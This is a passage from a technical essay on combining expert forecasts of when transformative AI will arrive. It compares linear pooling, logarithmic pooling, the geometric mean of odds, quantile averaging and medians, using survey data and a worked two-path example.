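Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match all three answers. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases the curve matched two answers and was far from the third. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance, which multiplies the odds by several hundred.

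The cause was the way of measuring errors. Squared error treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% changes a forecast far more than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. If the respondent gives a probability *p* and the curve gives *q*, the loss is

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)],

which grows without limit as *q* approaches 0% or 100% while *p* stays in between. He also tried curves flexible enough to pass through all three points exactly.

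Log loss, flexible curves and several other standard families all gave nearly the same combined forecast as the original method. Adamczewski suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

The agreement between curves shows that the choice of formula barely affects the published cumulative probabilities, but it doesn't show whether respondents had a trough in mind that the questions gave them no chance to express. When the answers are the 10%, 50% and 90% years, a smooth curve through them will usually have one hump whatever its formula, as the two-path example showed. Answers given as probabilities for fixed years are more informative, because a flexible curve will keep a flat stretch in them that a gamma curve would smooth over.

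Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, then drew the group's curve using the median shape and median scale. They cite evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. But the group's curve is also a gamma curve, so it can have only one peak, even if half the respondents were certain of 2032 and the other half of 2062.

### Two clusters at one date

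Adamczewski also plotted the distribution of respondents' probabilities at particular years. For all occupations, the results look at first like two camps. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, there is a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Adamczewski writes, "Opinion is extremely polarised." For all tasks, he found no strong clustering at any year.

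These clusters show that respondents disagree about a single year, not that the combined forecast has two peaks across years. Suppose a thousand experts are each sure of the date to within a year or two, and their dates are spread evenly from 2030 to 2150. If asked for the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2090, about half will say nearly 100% and the other half nearly 0%, yet their combined density is flat from 2030 to 2150.

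Whether the experts' probabilities form clusters depends on how much the experts disagree compared with how uncertain each one is. In a simple model, the experts' central dates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and so does each expert's own uncertainty. The probabilities they give for arrival by the middle date are spread evenly between 0% and 100% if the two spreads are equal. They cluster near 0% and 100% if the experts disagree by more than their own uncertainty, and around 50% if they disagree by less. In all three cases, the combined forecast is a single bell curve.

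The survey's raw answers fit this explanation fairly well. For all occupations, the median 10% and 90% dates were 40 and 100 years away, while respondents' 50% dates ran from 20 years at the 15th percentile to 200 at the 85th. Measured in standard deviations on a log scale, the disagreement between respondents was about three times as large as the typical respondent's own uncertainty. For all tasks, the median 10% and 90% dates were 5 and 50 years away and the 50% dates ran from 7 to 50 years between the same percentiles, so disagreement and uncertainty were about equal. A population with a single peak would therefore give strong clusters for occupations and hardly any for tasks, as Adamczewski found. This is only a rough check, because it compares medians of separate answers and uses only the respondents who gave years.

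Comparing answers for several years would help distinguish two camps from evenly spread dates. In the two-path example with two camps, the share of experts near 100% hardly changes between 2038 and 2045, because the fast camp is already near 100% and the slow camp's probabilities have barely begun to rise. If the dates are spread evenly, some experts move from one cluster to the other every year. For all occupations, Adamczewski found the median above the mean by 2200 and a majority near certainty by 2500, so many respondents do move eventually. But histograms this far apart can't show whether that movement pauses for a decade or two.

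### Means and medians on the same answers

The polarised answers also explain why the survey's headline depends on how the analyst combines it. Grace and colleagues took the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. The dates at which each version reaches 20%, 50% and 80% are:

| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% |
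| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

In Adamczewski's table, the mean for all occupations reaches 50% in 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. Besides averaging differently from the other rows, the last row pools the two questions and uses flexible curves. Adamczewski did compare means and medians on identical data for six milestones. In every case, the median is lower than the mean at first and higher later, so it makes the group look more certain of the date.

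In the early years most respondents give low probabilities, and a few high ones pull the mean up. Most probabilities are high in later years, but some respondents still give low ones even for dates centuries away. These pull the mean down, which is why the mean for all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median isn't affected by how far these low answers are from the rest.

With two clusters of nearly equal size, the median is also unstable. If 51 respondents say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2% and the mean is 49%. If two respondents switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98% while the mean moves to 51%. A steep rise in a median curve may therefore mean that the high cluster has become the majority, even though no individual respondent expects arrival to become much more likely at that time.

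Some other averages fail on these data. The mean number of years until all occupations are 50% likely to be automatable is about 784,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The geometric mean of odds, which averages log odds instead of probabilities, also fails, because for nearly every year some respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and such a value can force the average to the same extreme. Adamczewski got it to work only by limiting how extreme any answer could be. With limits at about 10% and 90%, it roughly matched the ordinary mean, but he thought such tight limits were hard to justify when half the respondents had answered questions about exactly those probabilities.

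### Testing whether the peaks are real

An analyst should first separate the answers by definition, question format and group of respondents. If each subset has one peak and only the combination has two, the second peak may come from the wording or the choice of respondents. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. Such a split may still reflect real disagreement, but the relative height of the peaks depends on how many people the researchers recruited at each conference.

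Round numbers can also create false peaks. All the median answers in years in the table above are multiples of five, and so are most of those in the 2018 survey. If people who think the answer is between 40 and 150 years mostly write "50" or "100", a plot of the 2023 answers will have spikes at 2073 and 2123 and a gap between them. The analyst can treat each round answer as a range. If people mainly choose among 20, 50, 100 and 200, then "50" might mean anything from 32 to 71 years, and "100" anything from 71 to 141. If a trough disappears after this step, rounding probably caused it. Probabilities need the same treatment, because a respondent who writes 0% may mean 1% or 3%.

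The next step is to plot every respondent. A simple way is to draw one horizontal line per person from the 10% date to the 90% date, with a dot at the 50% date, and to sort the lines by their dots. Two confident camps appear as two groups of short lines with a gap between them. If everyone is undecided between the paths, the lines are long and the dots are close together. In that case, the plot can't show whether each forecast has a trough. With a broad range of opinion, the dots form a steady slope. People who answered "never" go in a separate row at the edge of the same plot.

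Published charts usually show less than this. The chart in Grace and colleagues' paper shows a narrow band around the average and a random sample of individual curves. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. Adamczewski replaces it with a band that contains the middle half of the respondents. For 2048, this band runs from 1% to 60%, which shows the disagreement much better. But readers still need the individual answers, because the band would look the same whether the answers were clustered at its edges or spread evenly between them.

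If a trough is still there, it may be due to chance, especially in a small sample. The analyst can find the single-peaked distribution that fits best, draw many artificial samples of the same size from it, round the values as people round their forecasts, and count how often a trough at least as deep as the real one appears. If one appears in a fifth of the samples, the data give little reason to believe in two peaks.

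### When two groups make two peaks

Even if experts really do fall into two groups, their answers may have only one peak. The sum of two equally weighted bell curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint between them, so their sum has a trough there. With closer means, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint and the sum has its only peak there.

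Just beyond the limit, the trough between the two peaks is very shallow. It is 13% below the peaks when the means are 2.5 standard deviations apart and 36% below them at three, so a sample of a hundred people would often not show it. If the groups have unequal weights, the smaller one may not form a separate peak even when the means are farther apart.

On the log scale, the 50% dates for all tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.95 in the 2023 survey. Doubling a date moves it by 0.69, so the form of the question shifted the answers by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The difference between tasks and occupations, with medians of 20 and 70 years, is about 1.2 standard deviations. Both shifts are well short of two standard deviations, so if the answers are roughly bell-shaped on this scale, pooling them gives one broad hump. The combined distribution wouldn't show that the groups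 answered very differently, so a single hump doesn't prove that everyone was answering the same question or had the same path in mind.

The number of peaks can also change with the scale of the chart. Long-range forecasts are often easier to read on a log scale, where the distance from 5 to 10 years is the same as from 50 to 100. An equal step on this scale covers more years the later it comes, so the density per unit of log time is the density per year multiplied by *x*, the number of years from now. This raises the later part of the distribution relative to the earlier part.

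Suppose half the experts centre their forecasts on 5 years from now and half on 50, and each camp's forecast is a bell curve in log years with a standard deviation of 0.8, which puts about two-thirds of its probability within a factor of 2.2 of the centre. The centres are 2.9 standard deviations apart, so the combined curve has two clear peaks in log years. In ordinary years, the same forecast has one peak, less than three years from now, and then declines steadily because the later camp's probability is spread over too many years to make the curve rise again. A forecast can also have two peaks in ordinary years but only one in log years, because converting to log years multiplies the curve's height at each point by the number of years from now, which can fill in a shallow trough between the peaks.

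The two-path example has two peaks on both scales, but which peak is higher depends on the scale. In ordinary years, the peak at 2032 is four times as high as the one at 2062. On a log scale of years since 2026, the later peak is about one and a half times as high as the earlier one. The probability of arrival between any two dates is the same on both charts. An analyst who reports two peaks should therefore name the scale and give the probability of arrival before, during and after the trough.

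## Choosing a rule for combining distributions

After checking the individual answers, the analyst needs a rule for combining them into one distribution. Five pooling rules are common for dates. If all the experts submit the same distribution, every rule returns it unchanged, so if each expert gives the fast and slow paths even odds, the result is always the two-path example. The choice of rule matters when the experts disagree. Suppose, for instance, that half are sure of the fast path and half are sure of the slow one.

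### Five formulas

In the formulas, *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) is the probability expert *i* gives to transformative AI arriving by year *t*, *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) is the corresponding density, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the expert's weight. The weights add up to 1.

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities for each year:

*F*(*t*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + …

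Averaging the densities gives the same distribution. This is the mixture formula with experts in place of paths.

The logarithmic pool, or log pool, multiplies densities instead of adding them:

*f*(*t*) = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*t*)<sup>*w*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *f*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)<sup>*w*<sub>2</sub></sup> × … ÷ *C*

Dividing by the constant *C*, the total area under the product, makes the probabilities add up to 100%. One factor near zero pulls the product towards zero, so a year gets a high density only if no expert comes close to ruling it out.

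The geometric mean of odds does something similar with cumulative probabilities. For each year, the analyst converts every expert's probability into odds, *O*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) ÷ (1 − *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)), and computes

*O*(*t*) = *O*<sub>1</sub>(*t*)<sup>*w*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *O*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)<sup>*w*<sub>2</sub></sup> × …

The combined probability is then *O*(*t*) ÷ (1 + *O*(*t*)).

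Quantile averaging works on dates. If *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*u*) is the year by which expert *i* thinks arrival has probability *u*, the combined year is

*Q*(*u*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*Q*<sub>1</sub>(*u*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*Q*<sub>2</sub>(*u*) + …

The combined 10% year is the average of the experts' 10% years, and the same rule applies to every other percentage. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of research, traces the method to a 1912 paper by Vincent, and many statisticians call the result a Vincent average.

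The year-by-year median takes the middle one of the experts' cumulative probabilities in each year.

When the experts' forecasts are plotted as cumulative curves, the linear pool averages the heights of the curves at a given year, and quantile averaging averages the years at which they reach a given height. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls these vertical and horizontal averaging, and proposes averaging along slanted lines as a compromise.

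### The rules on the two-path example

The five rules give very different forecasts for the same two camps:

| Rule | Peak | Median | Standard deviation | Arrival by 2037 | Arrival between 2035 and 2042 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 2032 and 2062 | 2038 | 16 years | 49.7% | 3.6% |
| Log pool of densities | 2034 | 2034 | 2.7 years | 88% | 32% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2038 | 2038 | about 2 years | 27% | 93% |
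| Quantile averaging | 2047 | 2047 | 5 years | 2.3% | 15% |
| Year-by-year median, 51 of 100 experts in the fast camp | 2032 | 2032 | 2 years | 99.4% | 7% |
| Year-by-year median, 49 of 100 experts in the fast camp | 2062 | 2062 | 8 years | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Only the linear pool keeps both peaks.

Quantile averaging has the same mean as the linear pool, 2047, but has a single peak there. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives a short proof that averaging the quantiles of bell curves always produces another bell curve. The year at which a bell curve reaches a given cumulative probability is its centre plus its standard deviation times a number *z* that depends only on that probability. That year is 2032 + 2*z* for the fast camp and 2062 + 8*z* for the slow camp, so the average is 2047 + 5*z*. The resulting bell curve puts about two-thirds of the probability between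 2042 and 2052, a decade to which the slow camp gives about 10% and the fast camp less than one in a million.

The result of quantile averaging also depends on the scale the analyst uses for time. The two camps' medians are 6 and 36 years from 2026, which average to 21 years, or 2047. Averaging them on a log scale gives √(6 × 36), or about 15 years, which is 2041. The other four rules do not depend on the scale, except that a median over an even number of experts can shift slightly if it requires averaging two middle dates.

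The log pool puts the combined centre close to that of the more confident camp. When it combines bell curves, it weights each centre in proportion to one over the variance. The variances are 4 and 64, so the fast camp counts 16 times as much as the slow camp although it has no more members, and the combined centre is (16 × 2032 + 2062) ÷ 17, or just before 2034. If the slow camp also had a standard deviation of 2 years, the log pool would peak at 2047, when neither camp expects transformative AI to arrive.

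The constant *C* measures how much the experts' distributions overlap, and it is 1 if all the experts agree. In the example it is only about 0.025, so the camps' distributions barely overlap, and the log pool multiplies that overlap by 40 to bring the total probability to 1. An analyst who uses this rule should report *C*, since a low value is a sign that the combined forecast rests on little agreement.

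The geometric mean of odds produces the most surprising result, because it puts 93% of the probability in seven years to which the linear pool gives less than 4%. In 2037, the fast camp's odds are about 160 to 1 that AI has arrived, and the slow camp's are about 1,100 to 1 that it hasn't. The slow camp is more certain, so the combined odds are 2.6 to 1 against arrival. By 2040, the fast camp's odds are more than 31,000 to 1 for arrival and the slow camp's are only about 335 to 1 against, so the combined odds are nearly 10 to 1 in favour. The combined probability rises from 27% to 91% in three years because the fast camp becomes more certain than the slow camp, even though neither camp thinks AI is likely to arrive in those years.

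The geometric mean of odds has the same median as the linear pool, 2038. This is because, with two equally weighted camps, both rules reach 50% in the year when one camp's probability that transformative AI has arrived equals the other's probability that it hasn't. In the example, both probabilities are about 0.13% in 2038. But the geometric mean of odds gives a density of about 26% a year in that year, more than 180 times the linear pool's.

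Both logarithmic rules almost eliminate the slow camp's view from the combined forecast. Half the experts are sure that transformative AI is decades away, and the linear pool gives a 47% chance that it arrives after 2050. The log pool and the geometric mean of odds both put that chance below one in 500 million.

The year-by-year median reflects only the larger camp. If the experts within each camp give identical forecasts and 51 out of 100 belong to the fast camp, the median matches the fast camp's forecast in every year, and the median date is 2032. If two people change sides, that date jumps to 2062, and the median probability of arrival by 2040 falls from nearly 100% to 0.3%. The same switch moves the linear pool's median date from about 2036 to about 2045, but it never changes the pool's cumulative probability by more than two percentage points in any year.

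Adamczewski chose the median partly because taking the middle probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year at each probability, unless the panel is split exactly in half. With 50 experts in each camp, there are two middle values, and the convention is to average them. Averaging the two middle probabilities gives the linear pool, while averaging the two middle years gives quantile averaging, so the "median" could have two peaks or one, depending on the method.

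### Matching the rule to the reason for disagreement

Epidemiologists have thought about this choice more than most because they regularly combine outbreak models without an outcome to test the combination against. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, advise choosing a rule according to why the predictions differ. The linear pool makes sense if each prediction describes a different possible future, while quantile averaging makes sense if each is a noisy estimate of a single distribution, because the differences are then like sampling errors and should cancel. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret the linear pool more precisely, treating an expert's weight as the probability that the expert's distribution is the true one.

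Experts who accept the same path can easily differ because of noise. Suppose ten people all think current methods will lead to transformative AI and have seen the same trends in computing power. If one says 2031 and another 2033, they may have drawn slightly different lines through the same data. Averaging their dates is reasonable, and the linear pool would be too spread out because it treats the scatter in their estimates as uncertainty about the world. But the 30-year gap between the two camps is not noise around a shared belief in 2047.

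The linear pool tends to be underconfident even when experts don't hold rival models. Howerton and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself well calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. For example, one expert might have studied all the evidence and correctly say 90%, while another has seen none of it and says 50%. Both can be perfectly calibrated over many such questions, but the linear pool gives 70% when the evidence supports 90%.

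A common remedy is to trim the pool by dropping the highest and lowest probabilities for each year before averaging. Taken to the extreme, trimming leaves only the median. Trimming suits a panel with a few outliers but distorts the result for one with two camps. Suppose 60 of 100 experts are in the fast camp and the analyst drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest probabilities. That leaves 40 fast and 20 slow experts, so the fast camp's share rises from 60% to 67% without any new evidence.

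The log pool suits experts who each know something that rules out part of the range. Suppose that transformative AI could arrive early, in the middle or late, and that two experts start by thinking these equally likely. One then learns that an early arrival is almost impossible, and the other learns that a late one is:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert | 0.1% | 49.95% | 49.95% |
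| Second expert | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Log pool | 4% | 92% | 4% |

The log pool is much closer to the right answer because only the middle period remains plausible given both pieces of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a similar example to show that logarithmic pooling gives substantial weight to experts' low probabilities, while linear pooling does not.

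In the two-path example, the logarithmic rules favor the late 2030s because the slow camp nearly rules out earlier dates and the fast camp nearly rules out later ones. This would be sound if each camp knew a fact that the other lacked. But they rule out those dates only because the fast camp assumes that current methods are enough and the slow camp assumes that they are not. One of these assumptions is false, and the low probabilities that follow from it provide no information about the date.

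There is also a mathematical way to describe the difference. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that the log pool is the distribution with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence to the experts' distributions. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it depends on the direction. In the log pool's version, it is

∫ *f*(*t*) log[*f*(*t*) ÷ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)] d*t*,

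which becomes very large if the pool puts probability on years that expert *i* nearly rules out. The linear pool minimises the average of the reverse version,

∫ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) log[*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) ÷ *f*(*t*)] d*t*,

which becomes very large if the pool leaves out years that expert *i* thinks likely. So the log pool avoids whatever any expert rejects, and the linear pool covers whatever any expert believes.

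### When experts are less than certain

Real experts rarely give the other side's path no chance at all, and a small concession changes the logarithmic rules' results enormously. Suppose each camp keeps the same dates for each path but gives the other camp's path a probability of 1% or 10%. The chance of arrival between 2035 and 2042 is then:

| Probability given to the other camp's path | Linear pool | Log pool of densities | Geometric mean of odds |
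| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.6% | 32% | 93% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 8% |

The linear pool doesn't change, because 90% and 10% average to the same 50% as 100% and 0%. With concessions of 10%, the log pool has two peaks and looks nearly the same as the linear pool. Even the geometric mean of odds levels off between the peaks, because in the late 2030s one camp says about 90% and the other about 10%, and for years these average to about 50%.

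The extreme results in the first row therefore come from taking the thin tails of two bell curves literally. An expert who says "2032, give or take two years" hasn't thought about whether the chance of a date after 2042 is one in three million or one in thirty, but the results of the logarithmic rules depend heavily on that probability. Before using either rule, an analyst should ask each expert how likely it is that their whole account is wrong.

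Quantile averaging does no better when each camp gives some probability to the other's dates. If each gives them 10%, the average puts about a tenth of the probability near 2030, another tenth in the late 2060s, and the remaining 80% around 2046, in the trough between the peaks. The method also fails when an expert puts enough probability on "never". An expert who gives "never" a 60% chance has no 50% year, so the panel's average 50% year is undefined.

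### Two consistency tests

Statisticians have also tried to choose between the rules by checking whether the order of the analyst's steps changes the result. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines two such tests. A rule has the marginalization property if pooling the experts' full distributions and then reading off the probability of an event gives the same result as pooling the experts' probabilities for that event. A rule satisfies external Bayesianity if pooling first and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as letting the experts update first and then pooling.

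The linear pool passes the first test and the log pool fails it. Applying the log pool to the camps' full distributions gives an 88% probability of arrival by 2037. Applying it only to their probabilities of arrival by 2037 gives 27%. The second method, applied separately to each year, is the geometric mean of odds. The 61-percentage-point gap arises because the first method uses each camp's probabilities for all arrival years, while the second uses only its probability of arrival by the year in question.

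The log pool is externally Bayesian if its weights add up to 1. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that it is the only such rule among those in which the combined density at a point depends only on that point and the experts' densities there. The linear pool is not externally Bayesian, because its result depends on whether the analyst pools before or after the experts update. Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by 2037. If the analyst pooled the camps beforehand, nearly all of the remaining probability belongs to the slow path, and the chance of arrival by 2045 is 2.2%. If the camps update first and the analyst then weights them equally again, the chance is 51%, because the fast camp now puts its whole distribution in the next few years and still has half the weight.

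That inconsistency comes from keeping the weights equal. The fast camp gave what happened a probability of 0.6%, and the slow camp gave it 99.9%. An analyst who reduces the fast camp's weight accordingly gets 2.2% in either order. The log pool also gives the same answer in both orders, but its weights stay fixed. It puts the chance of arrival by 2045 at 99.98%, even though the camp behind that forecast has just been wrong about something it thought nearly certain.

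*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result by O'Hagan and colleagues that no formula can pass both tests. It also reports that the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek doubted that the tests matter much, because a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave as one person's beliefs should. Their objection is fair when a committee only wants a summary of its members' opinions, but it is less convincing when a planner will adopt the pooled forecast and revise it as news comes in.

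*LLM-Prior* (2025) favours the log pool, with a further argument based on a theorem by Carvalho and colleagues about log-concave distributions. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never bends upwards. All bell curves have this property, as do gamma curves that rise to a peak, but no distribution with two peaks does. According to the theorem, the log pool is the only rule that always combines log-concave distributions into another log-concave distribution. This is convenient for calculation, and reassuring if the experts basically agree. But if experts with log-concave forecasts are split into two confident camps, the combined forecast cannot have two peaks, so it will not show their disagreement.

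The properties of all five rules, with fixed weights, are as follows:

| Rule | Best suited to | Marginalization | External Bayesianity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | Rival models | Yes | No |
| Log pool of densities | Experts who each rule out different dates | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | Different evidence about a yes-or-no question | No | Only for a single yes-or-no question |
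| Quantile averaging | Noisy versions of one belief | No | No |
| Year-by-year median | Noisy versions of one belief, with outliers | No | No |

### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

Many forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds (the logarithmic rule) as the default for combining probabilities, mainly because an ordinary average barely changes when a very low probability gets even lower. If one expert says 50% and another says 0.1%, the average is about 25%, and it would be about the same if the second expert had said 0.001%. An expert with good evidence that an event is nearly impossible can't convey that through the average. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* applies the logarithmic rule to the same example and gets about 3%. It interprets the rule as averaging the evidence behind the experts' probabilities, since evidence multiplies odds and so adds to their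 logarithms.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. Suppose exactly one of the events A, B and C will happen. The first expert gives A 50% and the others 25% each, the second favours B in the same way, and the third favours C. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.5%. A reader suggested scaling the probabilities up to total 100%. The author replied that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

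The flaw that caused the 2.5-point shortfall can have a much larger effect on forecasts of arrival dates. In the two-path example, the geometric mean of odds gives 6.7% for arrival by 2035 and 99.3% for arrival by 2042, which leaves 93% for the years between. If the analyst instead asks both camps directly how likely arrival is between 2035 and 2042, the fast camp says 6.7% and the slow camp 0.6%, and the geometric mean of these odds corresponds to 2%. The rule therefore gives the same event a probability of 93% or 2%, depending on whether the analyst subtracts two combined probabilities or combines the camps' direct answers.

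Each rule is also vulnerable to a different kind of expert error. Log odds have no lower limit, so a single careless answer near 0% can pull the combined forecast arbitrarily close to 0%. Another reader of the essay described the reverse case, in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 20 million, which is much more sensible. Someone who knows how lotteries work would ignore the tenth person, but a formula provides no way to identify which unusual answers are mistakes.

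A third reader simulated experts who all watch the same evolving evidence but stop at different, unknown times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities. Averaging log odds gives these experts more influence, and it did better than averaging probabilities in a wide range of simulated settings. An extreme probability can therefore be a sign that an expert knows more, but in a dispute between rival models it may only show how firmly the expert believes in one of them.

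Neither average is right when experts have independent evidence. In the essay's example, two experts start at 50%, collect separate evidence, and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, so their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, and the combined probability should be 10%. Both averages give 25%. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, the philosophers Dietrich and List (2014) recommend geometric pooling when experts share the same information. When each expert has private information, as in this example, they recommend multiplying the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them. They argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure for reaching a collective view, but not on epistemic grounds.

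Dietrich and List's argument is about combining people's opinions, and it is weaker for combining mutually exclusive models. If exactly one of two paths is true, only a linear mixture of the paths obeys the law of total probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* similarly defends the ordinary average for someone who believes that one of several models is roughly correct but doesn't know which. Philosophers still disagree about the general case, and Elkin and Pettigrew's book *Opinion Pooling* compares the linear, geometric and multiplicative rules.

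An analyst who has asked about each path separately can use different rules for different parts of the forecast. Suppose the fast camp gives the fast path a 99% chance and the slow camp gives it 10%. The ordinary average is 54.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 77%, because odds of 99 to 1 are much further from even than odds of 1 to 9. Either figure could be defensible, depending on whether the fast camp's confidence reflects better evidence. If the experts' differences over dates within each path look like noise, the analyst can combine those dates by quantile averaging, then mix the two resulting distributions linearly, using the chosen probability as the weight on the fast path. The final forecast has two peaks with either average, and the choice affects only their relative sizes.

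### What timeline aggregators do

Epoch AI made a similar division in a 2023 review of forecasts, which is now mainly of historical interest. Eight staff members weighted five quantitative models of when transformative AI or AGI would arrive and, separately, five judgement-based forecasts. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each. It combined the models with a linear pool because each starts from different assumptions, and it used the weights as proxies for the probability that those assumptions are right. It combined the judgement-based forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, reasoning that these forecasters had already considered everything they knew.

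| Model | Weight | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Linear pool | | 27% | 54% | 2089 |

The combined median of 2089 falls between the models that forecast arrival around the middle of this century and those that forecast it after 2100, and no model's median is near it. The judgement-based forecasts had medians from 2039 to 2060 and a combined median of 2045, which is a more natural summary because the individual medians were close together.

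Epoch AI's reason for using the linear pool is sound in principle, but the five models are not really rival paths to advanced AI. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, is one such path. The semi-informative priors model doesn't specify a path and instead estimates the chance of success in a given year from how long researchers have been trying. That estimate could be reasonable whichever path led to advanced AI, so the weights can't strictly be probabilities of mutually exclusive assumptions.

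According to the review, the combined results for the models depend on the weights and even more on the method of combining them, but the probabilities in its table are less sensitive to the method than this suggests. Applying the weights directly to the models' probabilities, without the fitted curves, gives 29% for 2050 with the linear pool and 24% with the geometric mean of odds. Both rules give 51% for 2100. The rules nearly agree because none of the models is close to certain at either date. Quantile averaging would make a bigger difference, because the insights-based model's median is after 3000, which helps push the average median past 2100.

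The weights matter more for these probabilities. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 14% and another gave it 83%. Those weights imply probabilities of about 33% and 69% that transformative AI arrives by 2100, so the first person's median would fall after 2100 and the second's well before it.

The rule also hardly matters for the two forecasters whose disagreement Patel published in November 2026. If Kokotajlo's "above 50%" is taken as 50% and Erdil's figure as 20%, ordinary averaging gives a 35% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and the geometric mean of odds gives 33%. People combining moderate probabilities like these can use either rule, but they need to be more careful with distributions over many years, where even moderate forecasters may give some periods almost no probability.

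Metaculus lets each forecaster enter a forecast with several peaks. According to its current FAQ, a forecaster answering a question about a date can combine up to five logistic curves, which look much like bell curves, and choose a weight for each. Someone who held the two-path forecast could enter it almost exactly with two curves. If the question has an open upper boundary, the forecaster can also put probability beyond the end of the range to cover "much later" or "never".

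The FAQ is less clear about what happens to those peaks when Metaculus combines the forecasts. It describes the Community Prediction as based on a median of users' latest forecasts, with more recent ones weighted more heavily, but doesn't explain how this works for whole curves on date questions. If Metaculus takes the median of the cumulative probabilities in each year, a panel with two confident camps will show only the larger camp's peak. If it averages the curves, both peaks will remain. Anyone who quotes a Metaculus date should find out which method it uses or look at the shape of the curve. The table below the chart doesn't show that shape, because it gives only the median, the 25% and 75% dates, and the probability outside the range.

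Weighting forecasts by recency can move the Community Prediction even if nobody has changed their mind. If people in the fast camp follow AI news closely and update every month, while those in the slow camp see no reason to update theirs, the prediction will move towards the fast camp. The camp that updates more often may well be better informed, but it would gain the same weight if it were only more active.

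Medians also cause problems when Metaculus asks about several related events. The FAQ warns that when a page groups separate yes-or-no questions, the Community Predictions don't have to add up to 100%, even if only one of the events can happen. Multiple-choice questions do require each forecaster's probabilities to add up to 100%. The FAQ's example, "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?", asks forecasters to divide their probability among mutually exclusive scenarios for how advanced AI might first arrive, which is very close to asking for the probability of each path.

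Metaculus has also announced questions on which forecasters give two full distributions, one if a yes-or-no condition comes true and one if it doesn't. The current FAQ describes only conditional questions with yes-or-no answers, so the feature may no longer be available for new questions. If it is still available, a condition such as "AI companies' computing power stops growing before AI can do AI research" would let forecasters give separate dates for two paths. An analyst could then combine the two distributions with a linear pool, using the community's probability for the condition as the weight.

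## Evidence on which combining rules forecast well

Economists, epidemiologists and risk analysts combine forecasts of events whose outcomes are soon known, so they can check which pooling rule is most accurate. No rule is best in every case. The linear pool tends to do better when experts are overconfident and disagree widely, while quantile averaging can do better when experts largely agree and judge their own uncertainty well.

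### Scoring a combined forecast

The tests use four scores:

- The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the value that came true. Higher is better.
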